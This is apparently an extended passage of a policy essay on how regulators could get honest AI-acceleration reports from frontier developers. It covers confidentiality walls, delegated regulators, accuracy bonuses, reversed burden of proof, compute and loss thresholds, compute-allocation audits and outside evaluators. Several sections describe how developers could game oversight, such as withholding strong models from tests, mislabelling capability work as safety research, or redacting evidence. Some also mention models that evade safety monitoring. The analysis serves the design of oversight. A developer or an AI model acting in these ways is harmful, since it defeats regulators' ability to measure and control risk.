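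American statistical agencies make a similar promise to companies. By law they may use confidential answers only for statistics, and an official who discloses them can go to prison for up to five years.

Laws that keep reported data confidential can have gaps. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand the copies of census forms that a paper company had kept in its own files, because the law protected only the government's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. Congress can also lift confidentiality in an emergency. It did so for census records in 1942, and the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer later found that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

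Acceleration figures are hard to protect in this way because so few companies produce them. If an agency published an average of 1.7 for three developers, one that had reported 1.5 would know that the other two averaged 1.8. Removing names also makes these figures lose more of their value than an account of a confusing runway sign would, because a regulator that wants to match duties to speed has to know which company is fast. A wall is therefore better suited to reports about incidents and methods. It could also support a flat schedule by assuring developers that nobody will quietly use their figures to set the next one, although a regulator could still get information from a company's share prospectus.

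### A regulator with different aims

A legislature that can't commit to a policy may still be able to bind itself by appointing a regulator for a fixed term, knowing that the regulator will want to act differently than the legislature would.

In *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects*, Fiocco and Strausz (2014) study a company that provides a service for two periods. Its costs are low or high, and a low-cost company wants to appear high-cost so that the regulator pays it more. They find that a regulator who cares only about consumers, not company profits, can weaken the ratchet.

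Suppose the service is worth 12 to consumers in each period and costs a company either 4 or 8 to provide. Nine companies in ten have low costs, the second period counts for slightly more than the first, and the legislature values profit at half as much as consumer benefit. In the second period the regulator can offer to pay 8, which any company will accept, or 4, which only a low-cost company will accept. A regulator who shares the legislature's values offers 8 to companies that claimed high costs unless at least two thirds of them are lying, while a regulator who cares only about consumers offers them 4 if at least half are lying.

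The consumer-minded regulator can therefore persuade 89% of low-cost companies to reveal their costs in the first period. The other 11% then make up exactly half of the companies claiming high costs, so the regulator offers 4 and the liars gain nothing. The other regulator would have to tolerate twice as many liars to make the same threat believable, and does better by offering everyone 8 at the start and learning nothing. Even by the legislature's own measure, appointing the consumer-minded regulator raises the first-period benefit from 5.8 to 6.4. But high-cost companies get no work, and the appointment is worthwhile only if more than about 86% of companies have low costs.

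Evans, Levine and colleagues (2011) use a different model in *Delegation to Independent Regulators and the Ratchet Effect* and recommend the opposite, a regulator who is friendlier to industry than the government is. Such a regulator will let a company keep some profit after it reveals that it is efficient, so the company needs a smaller reward for revealing this. In their main simulation, the government gives profits and consumer benefits equal weight, and the best regulator gives profits a weight of about 1.45. Delegating to that regulator closes around 15% of the gap between the result without delegation and the ideal with full information. A regulator only a little friendlier than the government does slight harm, and the harm quickly becomes much greater as the weight rises above 1.45.

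Both appointments narrow the gap between the duties that follow a high report and those that follow a low one. In the example with fast and slow developers, heavy duties cost 100, light ones cost 20, and the expected penalty for lying was 36. A tough regulator might raise the light duties to 60, and a lenient one might lower the heavy duties to 60. Either way, a lie saves a fast developer 0.9 × 40 = 36, which no longer exceeds the penalty. The tough regulator places a heavier burden on slow developers, while the lenient one leaves the public with less protection from fast ones. If too little protection is the worse mistake, the tough regulator is the better choice, although the burden on slow developers will be heaviest while fast ones are still rare.

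Companies have to be able to tell what kind of regulator they are getting. Evans and colleagues give the example of Tom Winsor, whom the British government chose as rail regulator in 1999. He had a reputation for favouring passengers. Before he took up the post, he made announcements about a forthcoming price review, and shares in Railtrack, which owned the tracks, then fell by 35 pence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that delegation may only move the problem, because a government can find it hard to leave an independent regulator alone. The minister's warning in 1995 that he might have to act himself is an example.

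### Contracts that both sides want to change

A long contract protects a company better than a policy does, since the regulator can't tighten the terms without the company's consent. But it doesn't prevent changes that both sides want. An earlier version of the same paper (Fiocco and Strausz, 2012) cites work by Laffont and Tirole on this case, in which the regulator can guarantee a company's future profits but not the policy that produces them.

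In the example above, a contract could deter lying by giving no work in either period to any company that claims high costs. But once a company has made that claim, consumers would gain 4 by hiring it for the second period at a price of 8, and the company would lose nothing, so both would agree to cancel the contract. A low-cost company can foresee this, claim high costs, go without work in the first period and earn 4 in the second.

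An AI regulator could run into the same difficulty if it deterred false low reports by requiring an expensive audit of every developer that submitted a low report. Once the regulator was convinced that a developer really was slow, both would see the audit as a waste. If they dropped it, fast developers would learn that they could avoid an audit by convincing the regulator they were slow. A law could require a third party to approve any change to the audit requirement, but that would also slow sensible corrections.

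Consent can be less free than it looks. The electricity distributors could have appealed against the tighter control of 1995, but they agreed to it. The regulator had cut a favourable adjustment to their asset values from 50% to 15% instead of removing it, so they risked losing the rest if they appealed, and they were aware of the public mood.

Fiocco and Strausz also mention a weaker promise, from work by Baron and Besanko. The regulator may use what it learns, but only to set terms that are fair given that information, and the company must then comply. A developer that has to stay in the market might accept this if the law defined fairness in advance, for example by capping how much the developer's duties could grow in a year.

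### When the news is too serious to ignore

The most serious objection to all these devices is that a regulator that ignored news of rapid acceleration might leave people exposed to harm that no later rule could undo. When a price regulator ignores good news about costs, customers pay too much, but later prices can make up for it. The risk of irreversible harm also makes any promise to ignore news of acceleration harder to believe. A promise with sensible exceptions is probably more believable than one without any.

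The regulator needs to promise only that it won't use a developer's own reports to raise that developer's duties, and it can still act on other evidence. NASA's system makes a comparable exception for accidents and crimes.

The law could list the events that reopen a developer's duties and require someone outside both the company and the regulator to verify them. These might include the theft of a model, a model's break-in at another organisation, or an outside estimate that acceleration has passed a set level. Price regulators already use something similar. The Australian Energy Regulator adjusts a company's forecast during a control period for approved "pass-through" amounts, which cover events such as a tax change, and for certain large projects that may or may not go ahead.

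Suppose duties reopen when an outside estimate reaches 2.5. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With errors of that size, a check would mistakenly reopen duties for a developer truly at 1.9 about 4% of the time, and would miss a developer truly at 3 about 13% of the time. With four independent checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 16%. The real error rates would be higher, because the interval leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of method.

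Verification also takes time. METR needed eleven weeks, and a figure growing by 5% a month would rise from 2.5 to about 2.8 in that time. The law could impose temporary duties during the check that lapse automatically if the verifier does not confirm the event. METR could see only what Anthropic agreed to show, so a refusal of access would also have to be on the list. Otherwise a developer could prevent a reopening by keeping the verifier out.

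A list of triggering events can't include one that nobody has thought of. A general clause for "other serious developments" would cover such events, but the duty to consider comments from the public was a clause of this kind, and in 1995 a rise in share prices was enough to trigger it. Littlechild recounts a better outcome in an earlier case at the telephone regulator, where his counterpart, Bryan Carsberg, learned something new from a consultation, reopened the review, and changed only the part of the price control that it affected. A law could copy this limit, so that the theft of a model would reopen a developer's security duties but not its other duties.

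### How long a promise can last

Suppose the regulator sets duties that remain adequate until a developer's acceleration figure is a third higher than it was at the start, for example 2 for a developer that began at 1.5. If the figure grows by a fraction *g* each month, the duties remain adequate for

ln(4/3) / ln(1 + *g*) months.

| Monthly growth of the true figure | Longest safe period |
|---|---|
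| 1% | 29 months |
| 2% | 15 months |
| 5% | 6 months |
| 10% | 3 months |

The duties could not last five years at any of these rates. At 5% a month, they would last about as long as the longest gap Anthropic's policy allows between Risk Reports, so a regulator would reset them with almost every report.

Setting duties for short periods harms candour less than the experience of utilities suggests. A utility needs years to earn back the money it spends on cutting costs, but a truthful report requires no investment. If each report set duties for only six months, reporting one more point would cost the developer about 49, and it would understate by 0.12, compared with 0.86 in the five-year example. However, every report would then set duties, so the regulator would no longer receive candid reports between the ones that do.

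A regulator might make a better long-term commitment by fixing the formula that sets companies' duties rather than the duties themselves. RPI − X tied prices to an inflation index that no single company could influence, so prices could change every year without anyone reopening the agreement. A law could similarly tie duties to an outside index of AI capabilities for several years, and the duties would tighten within months if progress sped up.

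However, a leading developer can move such an index on its own by releasing a model or keeping it private. The choice of index would also matter. METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 with Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 with other companies' included, so a duty that began at 1.5 would apply under the first index but not the second.

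## Reporting rules that reward candour or depend less on the report

When research speeds up quickly, duties fixed in advance stay adequate for only a few months. If a regulator cannot ignore developers' figures for longer than that, it could reward developers for accuracy or base their duties on something other than their own reports.

### A bonus for the right forecast

The Soviet bonus reform of 1971 was meant to encourage accurate reporting. As Weitzman describes it, planners first gave a factory a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The factory could then choose a higher or lower target, which raised or lowered its planned bonus. At the end of the year, planners added to the bonus for each unit produced above the chosen target or deducted from it for each unit below.

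The factory gains β for each unit it adds to its target and α for each unit it delivers beyond the target, and it loses γ for each unit it falls short. If

α < β < γ,

a factory that knows what it can produce earns most by naming exactly that amount. A unit it has promised pays better than an unexpected one, and a promised unit that it fails to deliver loses more than the promise earned. Soviet guidelines told planners to set α at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

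The same scheme could apply to acceleration figures. Suppose a developer forecasts a figure *f* for the coming year, and an outside evaluator later measures *a*. With β = 4, α = 2 and γ = 7, the developer receives

4*f* + 2(*a* − *f*) if *a* is at least *f*, and

4*f* − 7(*f* − *a*) if *a* is lower.

The table shows what the developer earns if the evaluator measures 2.0. In the last column, the regulator also uses the forecast to set later duties, which cost the developer 3 per point.

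| Forecast | Payment | Payment minus later duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.4 | 6.8 | −0.4 |

The truthful forecast pays best without the later duties, but once they are counted, a forecast of 1.6 leaves the developer better off than 2.0, and an even lower one would do better still. Moving a low forecast one point closer to the truth earns the developer β − α = 2, so the developer tells the truth only if the later duties cost less than 2 per point. Larger payments would help, but β − α would have to exceed the cost of the later duties per point, which was 83 in the earlier planning example.

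Paying developers more for being faster may seem perverse, but the regulator can avoid this by subtracting 4*a* from every payment. This leaves a penalty of 2 per point for a forecast that is too low and 3 per point for one that is too high. The condition for truthful forecasting is the same, and a slow developer can no longer collect a reward for a high forecast and then leave the market.

A developer that is unsure of the outcome will shade its forecast. Weitzman shows that a factory in this position chooses a target that it has a probability of

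(γ − β) / (γ − α)

of reaching. Here that is 3/5, so the developer picks a figure that it thinks the evaluator's result has a 60% chance of matching or beating. Later duties costing *c* per point add *c* to the top of the fraction. With *c* = 1, only half of what the simple condition allows, the probability rises to 80%. If the developer expects a result around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, it forecasts 1.90 without the duties and 1.66 with them. The regulator could cancel the effect by raising β from 4 to 5, but it would need to know what the duties cost the developer.

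Weitzman left these multi-year effects out of his formal analysis. He thought the reform weakened the ratchet because planners were supposed to fix the rates for five years, though he noted that the instructions vaguely allowed them to reassign targets in extraordinary situations.

Suppose the regulator ties later duties to the measured result instead, again at 3 per point. The forecast no longer affects the duties, so the developer has no reason to understate it. But it now has a reason to influence the measurement. If it forecast 2.0 and is heading for 2.3, the extra 0.3 would earn it 0.6 but add 0.9 in duties, so it would rather hold the result at 2.0, perhaps by keeping a strong new model out of the tests until the evaluator has finished. It would not go below 2.0, since each point of shortfall loses it 7 and saves only 3 in duties. Under the version with penalties alone, the developer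 gains by planning for a low result from the start, because it can forecast 1.6, arrange for the evaluator to find 1.6, and incur no penalty.

Similarly, in Weitzman's model, managers who can raise output through extra effort pull a disappointing result up to the target. This helps planners who need to know how much steel will arrive. For an AI regulator, a close match between forecast and result could mean that the developer knows its own speed well, or that it can influence the measurement.

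Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a menu of this kind, called the information quality incentive, for network companies' spending forecasts. A company that forecast lower spending kept a larger share of any savings it then made. Ofgem left the incentive out of the price controls that began in 2021. The omission doesn't prove the incentive failed, but network costs are an easier case for such a menu than acceleration figures, because companies already record them in detail.

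### Heavy duties unless a developer shows it is slow

A law could instead impose heavy duties on every large developer and exempt those that can show their acceleration is low. It would then matter who bears the uncertainty in the estimates. Assume errors in the same proportions as in METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic. If a developer were exempt only when the whole 95% interval around its estimate lay below 2, it would need an estimate below about 1.36. If the regulator had to prove that a developer was fast, the whole interval would have to lie above 2, which would require an estimate above about 2.53.

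| True figure | Chance of heavy duties if the developer must prove it is slow | Chance if the regulator must prove it is fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 22% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 99% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 47% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 86% |

The reversed burden catches nearly every fast developer, but it also catches most of those at 1.5. Its main attraction is that it encourages candour, because a developer that has to prove it is slow gains from good measurement, whereas it would gain from keeping its records vague if the regulator had to prove it was fast. For example, halving the width of the interval would raise the chance of an exemption for a developer at 1.5 from 26% to 88%.

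The developer still chooses what evidence to submit. If it could run three independent studies and submit only the most favourable, its chance of an exemption at 1.5 would rise from 26% to 60%, even though its measurements would be no better. The law would therefore need to require developers to register each study before they see its results.

A developer can also be right about its risks and still fail to prove it, as METR found with Anthropic's February Risk Report. Under a reversed burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to run the larger and more detailed staff survey that METR recommended, or accept the duties. This seems reasonable when the missing evidence is a better survey. It would be harsh if no available method could settle the question, because no developer could then get the exemption in practice.

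### Making developers pay for old errors

Better data often arrive after a report has taken effect. A regulator could require each report to re-estimate the previous figures, and make a developer repay what it saved if an old figure proves too low.

A company that keeps its old models can rerun them on a new test and correct an old trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI has already published results for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on one fixed set of test data. METR made a similar retrospective judgement in November, when it reviewed Anthropic's August report and assessed whether the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold "at the time".

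Requiring developers to repay only what they saved does little to deter false reports. In the example with fast and slow developers, a false low report saved a fast developer 72 in today's money. If a later correction has a 40% chance of exposing the report, the expected repayment is only 29. The charge would have to be 180, two and a half times the saving, to remove the expected gain. Developers would have a reason to correct their own reports if doing so cost them 72 and being caught cost them slightly more than 180.

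A repayment rule can also penalise honest errors. Suppose an honest developer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each point is worth 100 in duties. If the developer repays when its figure was too low but gets nothing back when it was too high, it loses an average of 12 per report. It would start to overstate its figures to protect itself. Refunds for figures that were too high would remove this bias, but they would also reward a company for arguing that an old estimate was too high.

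Corrections should leave the first version visible, because a regulator that kept only the latest figures could not tell whether a developer's early estimates were usually too low. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's February report, one of the report as METR first received it and one of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends that readers use the first review.

The larger problem is that repayment recovers only the money the developer saved. If a company skipped a security test on a model in March and used that model to build its successor in April, a payment the following year would not make the successor any safer. Repayment suits duties that mainly cost money, such as fees and audits, much better than it suits testing or a delay.

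### Letting duties end

A developer has less to fear from a high figure if the duties end when its progress slows. In an earlier example, a high figure was worth 30 to the developer now and brought duties costing 5 a year. Permanent duties were worth 45 in today's money, so the developer understated. If it expects relief after three years, the cost is

5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 12,

and it would rather report the high figure. In fact any duty that ends within ten years would do.

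Relief gives a developer already under heavy duties a new reason to look slow. A regulator can reduce this risk by ending duties only after several outside estimates fall below a threshold lower than the one that triggered them. Suppose duties begin at 2 and end after three estimates in a row below 1.7. With errors like METR's, a developer still at 2.0 would get one such estimate 15% of the time, but three in a row only about 0.4% of the time if the errors are independent. A developer whose figure had fallen to 1.5 would have a 48% chance of relief at the first opportunity. If the same flawed method produces all three estimates, the errors will not be independent, and false relief will be more common.

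### Bands and probabilities

Reporting a broad band, such as "between 1.5 and 2.5", sounds like an easy way to weaken the incentive to shade an exact number. The arithmetic is less encouraging. With the earlier penalty of 200*d*² for a miss of *d*, a single threshold that costs 32 to cross tempts every developer up to 0.4 above it to report a figure just below. If the regulator splits that cost among four thresholds of 8 each, developers up to 0.2 above each one will hide. Twice as many developers then understate, by half as much on average, so the total understatement stays the same. (This assumes that true figures are spread evenly and that the thresholds are at least 0.2 apart.)

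A company may agree to publish a band when it would redact the exact figure, and a band does not imply more precision than the evidence supports. A well-placed band also avoids arguments over trivial differences. Estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 would both fall in a band from 1.5 to 2.5, but they are on opposite sides of Anthropic's threshold.

Developers could also report the chance that they are above a given level. That would have answered the main question left open by Anthropic's August wording, which was how likely the company thought it was to have reached 2. To reward honest probabilities, the regulator could charge the developer

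100 × (*p* − outcome)²,

where *p* is the reported probability and the outcome is 1 if a later measurement finds the developer above the level and 0 if it does not. A developer that believes the chance is 40% expects to pay 24 if it says so and 33 if it says 10%. The difference of 9 keeps it honest only as long as the lower probability would not save it more than 9 in later duties, which is the same weakness the forecast menu has.

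### Why compute tracks capability poorly

The regulator could impose duties when a developer's training compute or spending passes a fixed level, instead of relying on acceleration reports. European and Californian law already use such levels to decide which companies or models they cover. A developer cannot lower its count of training operations by rephrasing a survey, and a candid report about acceleration would not change its duties.

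Compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates had assumed far more compute.

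California's law covers a company if even one of its models exceeds 10²⁶ operations, but a rule applied to each model separately would have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous models. A commenter replied that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" releases.

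A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date fastest when research accelerates. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, algorithmic efficiency triples. The compute needed for a given capability then falls to a tenth in

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

If AI doubles the overall rate of progress while compute grows at its old pace, efficiency has to improve three times as fast, which means 27-fold a year. The same fall then takes

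ln 10 / ln 27 ≈ 0.7 years,

or a little over eight months. A legislature that chose a sensible threshold would have to revise it more than once a year.

Measured gains at small scale are slower but still large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. A regulator that counted only operations would have missed this improvement. The models used one ten-millionth of the compute in California's threshold, so the rate may differ at the frontier.

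Spending has the advantage that auditors already check it. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share relatively easy for companies to track, and suggest that governments collect the last two confidentially, possibly as industry totals. But a trigger based on spending would miss the event that matters here, because a laboratory's spending doesn't change if AI doubles what the laboratory gets from the same research budget.

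Size thresholds also determine only which companies a law covers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident, despite the company's size.

### Limits based on training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure closer to capability, pretraining loss. It measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. According to Kaplan's summary of the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

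Loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR staff member prefers loss to compute for that reason. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fit two straight lines to OpenAI's data and find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Nobody has established how much capability a given fall in loss produces, so this ratio should not be read as an acceleration figure of 7.

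Kaplan objects that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Faisal gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
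| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Developers could respond by training smaller models in the first stage and relying on heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be less safe. That would be a ratchet effect in what developers build, even if every number they published was correct.

A shared limit would also need a shared test. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the levels. A company that wanted to stay above a limit would have a stake in which text the test used.

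Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: how capable the finished model is, whether it can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The third is the acceleration figure again, and developers would have the same incentives when reporting it unless someone else measured it. He also proposes auditors who work inside the companies.

### Auditing where the compute goes

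Another approach limits how much compute a developer may spend on making its models more capable, whatever acceleration figure it reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year, though they are not very confident in any one detail.

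Under such a cap, a company would be tempted to mislabel its research rather than misreport its speed. It could call capability work "safety research", or run it on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. If 5% of the compute outside that category is disguised capability work, the sample has a 79% chance of including at least one disguised project. At 1%, the chance is 26%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

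Dean and Larsen think that, with further safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company was trying to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap might really be using 21%. Dean and Larsen propose publishing the disclosures where false statements carry legal liability, ideally in financial filings, and expect this would make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully.

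How a rule defines capabilities activities matters as much as how compliance is audited. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does. They exempt some work so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety and customer access, but they would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss a harmful one. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which is practical, but a clever idea that can be tested with little compute would escape the cap.

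### What an outside measurement needs

The menus, the reversed burden and the rules on relief all rely on a figure that the developer does not control. The easiest way to make an outside estimate is to use published data. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. This result does not determine the acceleration figure, and Anthropic could prevent such estimates by no longer publishing the code statistic.

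Better measurement requires private data. METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes metrics on both stages of training, training compute in each domain, scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model. The forecasts are especially useful because a company that expects 2.4 in its internal planning but reports 1.9 needs to explain the difference. An evaluator should also choose some of the tests and run them on stored copies of the models. METR received scores for the unreleased models but had no access to them, so it could not check whether Anthropic had tested them at full capability.

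These assessments take little labour. By Bot Mutiny's staffing figures, METR's assessment of Anthropic took little more than half a person-year. At that rate, four assessments a year at each of five developers would occupy about eleven people. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding them, since the companies under review also want to hire them.

How evaluators are funded still matters. Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations, but the companies also give it access and free use of their models. A regulator could charge developers a fee and choose the evaluator itself, so a critical report would not put the evaluator's next assignment at risk. Comparing developers with one another and rewarding employees who expose false records would provide further checks.

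Evaluators who stay inside a company could also spot changes sooner than a team that visits once a year. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and wants them to report incidents and monitor key metrics. As long as this arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it. Having evaluators on site may also not be enough if a developer is determined to game the review. METR said the methods it used in an earlier pilot review at Anthropic would not be robust to a company trying to do so.

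Redaction can undo much of the benefit. Suppose an evaluator has six equally good indicators with values of 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6, which average 2.0. If the developer removes the two highest because they reveal trade secrets, readers who average the rest will get about 1.8. Redaction can lower the estimate even if the developer doesn't intend it to, because the evidence of the fastest progress may well be the most commercially sensitive.

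METR's agreement with Anthropic contained a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In the example, the evaluator could therefore still publish 2.0. That freedom is more useful to a public reader than a few extra indicators.

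The evaluator should also be able to say whether a redaction was justified. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave unpublished evidence out of its February report. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could receive the complete evidence and rule on disputed passages. But the regulator would then hold the detailed figures that developers most fear it will use against them, so the law would have to specify which decisions it may base on those figures.
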